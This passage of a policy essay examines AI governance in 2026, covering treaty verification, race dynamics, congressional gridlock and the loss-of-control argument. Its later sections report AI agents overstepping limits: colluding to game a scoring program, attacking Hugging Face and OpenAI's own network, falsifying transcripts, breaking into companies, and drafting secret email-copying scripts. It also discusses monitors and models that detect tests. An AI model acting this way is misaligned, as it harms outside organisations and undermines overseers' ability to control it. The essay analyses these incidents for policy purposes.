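The UN cannot yet do that. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These give smaller countries a source of advice and a place to complain, but neither can inspect a company or stop a release. Many governments also seem reluctant to create new authorities. Forkast reports that in early September 2026 all members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, endorsed principles that advise against new regulatory bodies specifically for AI.

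After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

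According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the dialogue was under way by 11 November. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he says he expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could reduce the unilateralist's curse a little, since each side would learn about dangers the other had found, but it gives neither side any power over the other's releases.

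Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. The breach in Australia was an incident of that kind, but the agreement would not have obliged anyone to warn Australia. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

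### Hidden training and hidden research

Sceptics of any treaty doubt that inspectors could find violations. Kapoor and Narayanan's point that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium supports this doubt. Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors could track advanced chips as they track uranium. Only a few companies make the chips, a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and a large data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention.

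Research is much easier to hide. The authors estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that a few hundred of them are probably essential, so governments could interview many of them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But millions of people know the basics, and a small group might discover a method that needs only ordinary computers, which the authors admit would be hard to detect. Even trying to detect it would require an intrusive system, with officials tracking where scientists work and auditors sitting inside some organisations.

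However, inspectors only have to find projects large enough to be dangerous before those projects succeed, not every experiment. This is feasible as long as dangerous AI needs a great deal of computing power.

Time has weakened the draft in another way. It was meant to get governments to act before any developer had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Since the draft was written, OpenAI has sold a model that it rates Critical in cybersecurity. That rating does not mean that the model could cause a catastrophe, but governments negotiating a treaty now would have to consider controls on existing models, which would affect far more people and businesses.

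### Countries that cheat or refuse to join

A treaty can fail even if everyone can see the violation. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined and later left. The world has lived with those failures so far. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence could kill everyone, so their treaty would have to work every time.

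The treaty would also leave the world's AI chips intact. A country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly, and the others might have little time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories would give them perhaps a decade, but it would end many safe uses of AI, and the proposal deliberately omits it.

The threat of force may not deter a strong country. Only members would have promised not to treat a limited strike under the treaty as an act of aggression. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

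The institute's best reply is that cheating makes no sense if superintelligence would kill the cheater too. This deters only leaders who believe it. A president who shared the institute's view would want the treaty and have no reason to break it. One who agreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage would be strongly tempted to cheat and would expect rivals to do the same. Inspections can reassure leaders about what others are doing, but they can't settle which view is right.

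### The danger of a world monopoly

An institution strong enough to stop everyone else could itself become a danger. A joint laboratory that held the only superintelligence would have no rival to resist it and no foreign regulator to inspect it. If it made a mistake, there would be no competitor with a different approach to expose it. People who most fear concentrated power should therefore prefer an inspection agency to a monopoly, even though the agency is weaker.

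A halt avoids part of this problem because nobody gets superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, since a private company would probably build superintelligence and one to ten people might control it. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is far off or impossible, the treaty would create new powers to monitor chips and researchers to prevent something that would not have happened soon.

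The United States and China would hold most of those powers and could use them to keep other countries behind in AI. A long halt would also delay medical benefits for people alive now, which is why Bostrom prefers a brief pause in many cases.

The draft allows the council to admit more members and suggests openness and narrowly defined powers as safeguards. Seats for countries without frontier developers, such as Australia, would give their people some protection against a deal between the two leaders. But if each new member also got a veto, the council would find it harder to approve an inspection, or to end the halt once that was safe.

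## Why practice falls short of each ideal

As of December 2026, supporters of every position have reason to be dissatisfied. People who want a regulator can object that Congress has given no official a general power to refuse a frontier model. People who prefer markets and courts see too much unchecked executive power, since the White House forced two models off the market with a private letter and reviews others under unpublished rules. Those who trust developers can object to the same letter, while some Pentagon officials think developers still have too much say over military use. Voters have restricted data centres but have not voted on models. Supporters of international control have a dialogue between two governments, but it has no power to stop a release.

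Some would reply that, in the United States at least, there is no failure to explain, because choosing not to regulate is itself a public decision. Voters elected a president who opposes binding rules and a Congress that, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), "declined to pass legislation restricting" AI. Legislators did not overlook the subject, since POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress.

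This reply would be stronger if Congress had voted on a frontier-safety bill and rejected it. Instead, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess. A few people who control the agenda can keep a bill from a vote even if most members would support it. The lack of a law therefore shows only that nobody assembled the necessary votes and signatures, not that a majority preferred to have none.

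A good explanation of why practice falls short should fit two facts about 2026. In June the executive branch acted within days, under an existing power, to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models. Yet by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Five explanations are common: the race to develop AI, officials' lack of knowledge and staff, lobbying, slow and divided legislatures, and disbelief in the risk.

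### Racing between companies and between states

Developers who fear losing to a rival may cut safety work to save time, and governments that fear losing to another country may refuse to slow their own companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$.

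How much teams cut safety depends on their enmity, $e$, which measures how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0. A team with an $e$ of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an $e$ of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two companies that know each other's capability, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other company can overtake it by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $s-\Delta$ to that company, and staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. It will therefore overtake unless

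$$s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is $\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is smaller. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for two sizes of lead. A lead of 0.3 means the leader could accept 30% of the slowdown that complete safety would cause and still match a rival that took no precautions.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
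|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 67% |

A close race is more dangerous, but companies that don't much mind losing can still be careful. Less obviously, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk in the model. Suppose enmity is 1 and each company's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither company knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both companies know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because companies that find themselves in a close race cut almost all their precautions. More competitors also raise the risk, which reaches 80% with five companies that know nothing about anyone's capability.

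The model predicts that developers will weaken their precautions when rivals are close, and Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its promise to pause. Politicians make the same argument about countries. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson says that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump claimed in a post that President Xi would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", although China already requires filings for public chatbots and has proposed export licences for large models.

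But the same administration was willing to help Chinese developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. A government that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have approved these sales, although supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. OpenAI's pauses are another counterexample, since it stopped training its best models while rivals were close behind.

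Racing is a well-supported explanation of why companies hesitate to stop alone and why politicians reject a moratorium, but it does much less to explain why Congress has not passed milder measures. For example, a duty to report an escaped agent within 72 hours would hardly slow anyone down and would apply equally to every American developer.

### Officials' lack of information and staff

A regulator can't sensibly refuse a model it can't assess. Dario Amodei makes a related argument in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency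 laws first and asked for binding rules only later.

If lack of knowledge is what keeps governments from controlling AI, we would expect better-equipped governments to control it more. The American government is badly equipped. Its testing centre, a unit of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that this is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

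The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The government hired and fired one within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. An official told the site that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Proximity to the President might bring the centre money and attention, but critics fear that the White House could suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

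AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, would receive an additional £120 million. The budget later that month confirmed this and added £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

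Yet Britain is also the best counterexample. Its institute has a much larger budget than the European Commission's small unit but no legal power to refuse a release, while the Commission has obtained strong powers over models. Expertise makes control work better, but legislators evidently may not grant control to a body that has expertise, and they may grant it to one that has not yet built any.

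In the United States, reluctance to regulate may also have caused the shortage of staff. Congress and the White House have kept the testing centre small, though they could start to strengthen it by giving it more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to do so, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The shortage is well documented, but it is better evidence that American officials would regulate badly than that it kept them from regulating.

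### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies can pay lobbyists to oppose a bill and can support candidates who will vote against it. Companies that want to block a bill have an advantage, because its supporters have to win at every stage. Suppose a bill has to pass five stages (a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, the full Senate and the President) and has a 70% chance at each. If the chances are independent, it becomes law $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time. Lobbyists who halve the chance at one stage cut this to 8%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 24%.

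OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent more on lobbying in 2026. POGO, a watchdog group, counts about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier, and $37 million since the start of 2024. The three companies' filings for the quarter add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference between the two totals to the companies' accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

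AI companies' lobbying money did not all support the same policies. Anthropic, which drafted a bill to let a judge suspend models, spent more than OpenAI, its most direct competitor. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays figures from the Financial Times, gives $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI in the first half of the year. Adding the third-quarter filings brings the totals to about $5.6 million and $3.8 million.

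Campaign spending was much larger and more evenly divided. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Donors include | Amodei | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen |
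| Spending on the 2026 midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

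The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress there. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, and he lost. The spending against him could frighten other legislators, as the donors presumably intended. But so many OpenAI employees objected to it that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

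Reported spending may miss the more important kind of influence, personal access to officials, which lobbying forms don't reveal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cultivated a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Lobbying probably helps to stop AI bills, and the industry's resistance to a licensing system in the spring is a documented case. But the claim that money explains the whole gap between practice and the ideals is mostly assertion, because nobody has shown which bills would have passed without the lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation, but the super PAC figures contradict him.

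### Slow and divided legislatures

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so either party can usually block one. Even if opponents spend nothing, a bill can fail because the people who want a law can't agree on which one. If this explains the gap between ideal and practice, we would expect many AI bills to be introduced and then stall, and the executive branch or the states to act before Congress does.

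The longest dispute is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal bill to override them, because a president can't repeal a state law alone. New York's governor signed a state AI law, the RAISE Act, later that month.

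The dispute has since moved into the bills themselves. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Roll Call described in September would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. When Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November to keep stricter state laws, her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, did not immediately support the change, as Lau and colleagues report. The sponsors need votes from both parties, but they lose votes on one side when they make concessions to the other.

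Lawmakers also disagree about who should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give the lead role to the Commerce Department, the AI Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to the Energy Department. Different congressional committees oversee those departments, so their chairs gain or lose influence depending on which bill passes. Ted Lieu has privately proposed a special House committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has declined to rule one out, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but he then lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of it.

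Congress does sometimes make progress. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules and protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. House leaders of both parties also support adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Solender notes that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure and semiconductors after the shocks of 2020 and 2021. State legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have also acted.

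This explanation has the best direct evidence, because the participants have stated their disagreements on the record, but it is incomplete. Voters already see higher electricity bills, and both parties see China as a rival, which may be why Congress can act on those issues. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so legislators have to believe one is possible before they will act to prevent it.

### Disbelief in the risk

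People who think a danger is imaginary won't accept the burden of preventing it. Amodei recalls that most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, and that Anthropic struggled to persuade them that anything more than a hands-off approach made sense. If this explanation is right, support for regulation should grow as the dangers become easier to see, and it did grow after the summer's cyberattacks. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that those incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do.

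The two most powerful opponents of legislation were not persuaded. On 14 September Trump, who can veto a bill, called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax". The next day Johnson, who can keep a bill off the floor, said that warnings of extinction were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. It is reasonable to believe that both men oppose legislation partly because they doubt the danger.

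But they may have other motives. Trump has also described AI as a huge source of economic growth, and a politician who dislikes the cost of regulation has a reason to doubt the danger. Trump also dismisses the risk of extinction but not every risk from AI. Two weeks after the "hoax" post, he signed an accord that calls for companies to stop their models from hacking.

Believing in the danger doesn't settle what to do about it either. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted regulation to start with the industry, according to Roll Call. Senator Bernie Sanders and Amodei both believe in the danger, but Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models. Even if all of Congress agreed with them about the danger, it would still have to choose between Amodei's bill and Sanders's.

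### Which explanations fit both facts

The June order and the lack of a statute are hard to explain with a single cause that applies equally to the whole government.

| Explanation | The executive acted within days | Congress passed no statute |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Partly: the order excluded foreigners, but it also shut down an American company's best models for 18 days | Partly: racing explains the rejection of a moratorium better than the failure to require incident reports |
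| Lack of information and staff | Poor fit: a tiny testing centre did not stop the order | Weak fit: Congress could have paid for more staff |
| Lobbying | Poor fit: the order hit a company that was spending heavily in Washington | Plausible: it is easier to block a bill than to pass one |
| Slow and divided legislatures | Good fit: export control needed no new vote | Good fit: bills stalled over preemption and jurisdiction |
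| Disbelief | Good fit only if officials took jailbreaks seriously while doubting extinction | Good fit for Trump and Johnson, but not for the bills' sponsors |

The simplest explanation for the contrast is division in Congress. One department can issue a letter under export-control law, while a statute needs agreement among hundreds of people with different interests. Selective disbelief also explains why the President opposed a law instead of asking Congress for clearer powers, which division in Congress does not.

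Trump gave another reason for opposing new legislation in a post quoted by Roll Call. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. An executive that can already stop a model has little to gain from a statute that sets out when it may do so and lets judges check its reasons. We can't tell how much this affected Trump's opposition, but it would explain why his administration used a drastic power in June and yet opposed new legislation.

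The right remedy depends on why practice falls short. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a larger budget for CAISI would help, but it would not get a bill through a divided Congress. If racing were the main obstacle, a mutual agreement between companies or states would come first. If lobbying were the main obstacle, limits on campaign money would make sense, but they might do little here because the side that wants stricter AI rules apparently spent more.

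### What the November election changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote and will be able to compel companies to testify and hand over documents. Johnson will no longer control the House agenda, which removes one obstacle.

Congressional oversight needs no presidential signature, so it will probably come before legislation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate commerce committee, wants independent audits before release. The article also predicts that Congress will stop trying to override stricter state laws.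 Those states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

The election did not change the number of votes needed to pass a law. If all 56 Democratic senators supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to reach 60. Trump can veto the bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Alternatively, they could attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump badly wants to sign.

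Democrats also disagree among themselves. Their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies like those banks have. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should include, and had still not decided whether to override state laws or create a new Senate committee. Owen Daniels, a policy analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that Democrats might do well to find common ground with the White House's March legislative framework. AP lists child safety, electricity prices and censorship among the topics the framework covers, but not catastrophic risk.

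The next Congress should make it easier to tell some of these explanations apart. If a Democratic House can't agree on a frontier-safety bill, Republican disbelief can't be the main reason, and lobbying or rivalry between committees would be more likely explanations. If a bill passes both chambers with Republican votes and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle will have been one official, who was not up for election in 2026.

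## If the argument for loss of control is right

People who call the danger from AI a hoax and people who want to ban superintelligence disagree above all about whether people could lose control of an AI system that acts against their intentions. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own.
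2. At least one of these systems acts in harmful ways that its developers did not intend.
3. Tests fail to reveal this in time.
4. People cannot stop the system before the damage is irreversible.

A system can satisfy the first premise without being better than people at everything. Great skill at hacking, the persistence to work for days and access to other computers might be enough.

The second doesn't require malice or consciousness. Developers train models partly by rewarding results they can measure, so a model that gets good results by cheating may learn to cheat. But the argument only works if the misbehaviour is persistent, continuing even when the system meets an obstacle or a rule against it.

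The third premise could be true in several ways. A test may not resemble real use, a model may recognise the test and behave better during it, or staff may see a warning and misunderstand it. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because their behaviour becomes harder to understand (WPXI).

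The fourth premise is the most demanding. Most software stops when someone switches it off, so a runaway system would have to copy itself elsewhere, hide, or do its damage before anyone reacted. People who accept the argument reply that humans would have to stop such a system every time. Stuart Russell asked developers in November how humans could "retain power forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

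Moderate disagreements about each premise produce a much larger disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of catastrophe at $0.8^4$, or 41%. Someone who thinks each is 30% likely should put it below 1%. But these two people don't have to agree on which premise is weakest before they act, because halving the probability of any one premise halves the risk.

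### The July breach

The best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent to one another.

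OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. It told each one to break into a practice target through one specified flaw, and it meant the agents to work separately. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on impossible exercises found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Most were trying to fool the program that scored their work, which they believed would check whether they had used the right flaw. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

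Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents in contact with the others when the attack began, over 90% joined it. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. But agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. They falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but the investigators found only small tests, apparently aimed at the scoring program.

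These findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published text. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they made some drafting decisions with the worry that companies might be discouraged from inviting outsiders in future. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

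OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of the training. Most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, during training, and first reached the internet two weeks later. Attempts to get around the rules became more common during one training run, and the training then rewarded them. This may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

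An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed that problem and let the tests resume, and the attack followed within days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, more than two months after the first message.

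OpenAI had not used its customer safeguards in these tests. It later found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could make the model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. It also estimates that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If both figures are right, the model was much safer in the public product than in the laboratory. The outside investigators did not check either figure.

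### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, out of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, six led to break-ins at three organisations. The first break-in took place in April. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

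Six runs is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer running a million similar tests should expect about 43 such runs. The number could be higher if agents can influence one another, since nearly all the agents in contact in July joined the attack once it was under way.

Some failures appeared in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group of staff used internally. It failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again. Sheahan had already acknowledged in January, in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), that there are limits to what a developer can learn in the laboratory.

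Outsiders discovered at least one case before OpenAI disclosed it publicly. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour. Under those rules, it reported six more incidents in September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It reported another four in October and rated two of them critical, though it had taken months to discover or disclose those two (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

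In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects but is not sure that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

The full number of incidents is unknown. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that the company admitted at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the accusations as presented and says the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

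### Misconfigured tests or a real warning

Sceptics can describe the worst of these incidents as badly configured tests of systems that people had told to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models' hacking skills, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards for this purpose. Anthropic's models acted as if they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Fortune (2026) argued in July that OpenAI's agent was just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought it "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, developers need better test environments, and the incidents have little to do with who should approve a release.

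Sceptics are also right that people now blame AI too readily. When computer failures hit airlines, a bank and Microsoft in November, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the known causes were a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

The main reply is that nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed one method against one practice target, and many of them recognised that they were going further. Permission to attack that target doesn't excuse attacking another. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, describes a model getting around its restrictions to finish a task as the most classic alignment failure of all. The sceptics' explanation also doesn't fit the model that failed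 during internal use, or the agent that wrote the email scripts.

An October experiment provides some evidence for both sides. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody told them to break in anywhere, but they probed the live website of Epoch AI, another research organisation, for passwords and confidential results. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer account, adds that Epoch AI could not confirm which model was responsible. The instructions encouraged persistence, but real customers also give agents impossible tasks and tell them to keep trying.

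The sceptics' explanation therefore fits Anthropic's break-ins well but OpenAI's much less well. Better test environments would still help, but the researchers who studied the July breach say security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)).

### What would change people's minds

The incidents support the four premises to different degrees:

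| Premise | What the incidents add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are capable enough | Agents worked together for days and broke into professionally run systems | Nothing came close to a catastrophe |
| Their behaviour diverges | Agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, and training may have encouraged it | Agents mostly wanted a passing score; investigators did not find long-term aims |
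| Tests fail to reveal it | Staff misread early signs, and internal use exposed faults that tests had missed | Monitors that OpenAI already had might have given enough warning |
| Correction fails | Agents got back onto the internet after a first clean-up | People ended the July attack once they noticed it and cut off access |

The events of July support the second premise most and the fourth least. That is a good reason to take the argument seriously without treating those events as a small version of the catastrophe. An agent pursuing a passing score has no obvious reason to resist shutdown after it gets one, but it might resist before then if shutdown would make it fail.

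Developers' assessments go further than the evidence so far. OpenAI now says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible and that other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities. Dario Amodei wrote in September that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei sells the technology and has asked rivals to slow down, so people may suspect him of either understating or overstating the risk. But his forecast has a date, so if the best agents still can't do anything of the kind by September 2027, people who accept the argument should become less confident in its first premise.

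A reasonable sceptic should change their mind if an agent with the customer safeguards switched on did what OpenAI's agent did, or if an agent hid from its operators and kept running after they tried to stop it. Misbehaviour that survived training designed to remove it would also matter.

Believers need to be equally specific about what would change their minds. If they treat failed tests as proof that models are dangerous and clean tests as proof only that models are hiding something, no result could count against the argument. One solution is to deliberately train a hidden fault into a model and see whether an independent team can find it. If such teams nearly always found the planted faults, and then found nothing in ordinary models, believers should be much less confident in the third premise. A falling rate of incidents would also count against the argument, provided that outsiders could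 check the count.

### What follows for who decides

None of the four premises requires a system to have customers. A system can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, so a body that can only refuse releases may act too late. This weakens the case for a regulator that only approves finished products. It also weakens the case for markets, because customers can't reject a product they have never seen. Developers are indispensable because only they can stop a training or test run within minutes, but they are also the ones who want it to continue.

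The premises also don't require anyone to have bad intentions. Checking who customers are, screening their requests and keeping foreigners out would not have helped in July. The national security executive loses the advantage of export control, its main tool so far, though its ability to act quickly would still be useful. It matters more which computers an agent can reach, who is watching it and who can switch it off.

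Compensation also can't be the main protection if the harm is irreversible. Since the damage could reach every country, people abroad have as strong a claim to protection as the developer's neighbours. National control is therefore incomplete, especially if there are many developers and the most optimistic one can act alone. This makes the case for an international body or a ban much stronger.

Someone who expects only damaging accidents that people can recover from reaches a different result, and can treat the Hugging Face breach as a typical case rather than a warning of something larger. California says that the company's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. That is a real loss, but a court can put a dollar amount on it.

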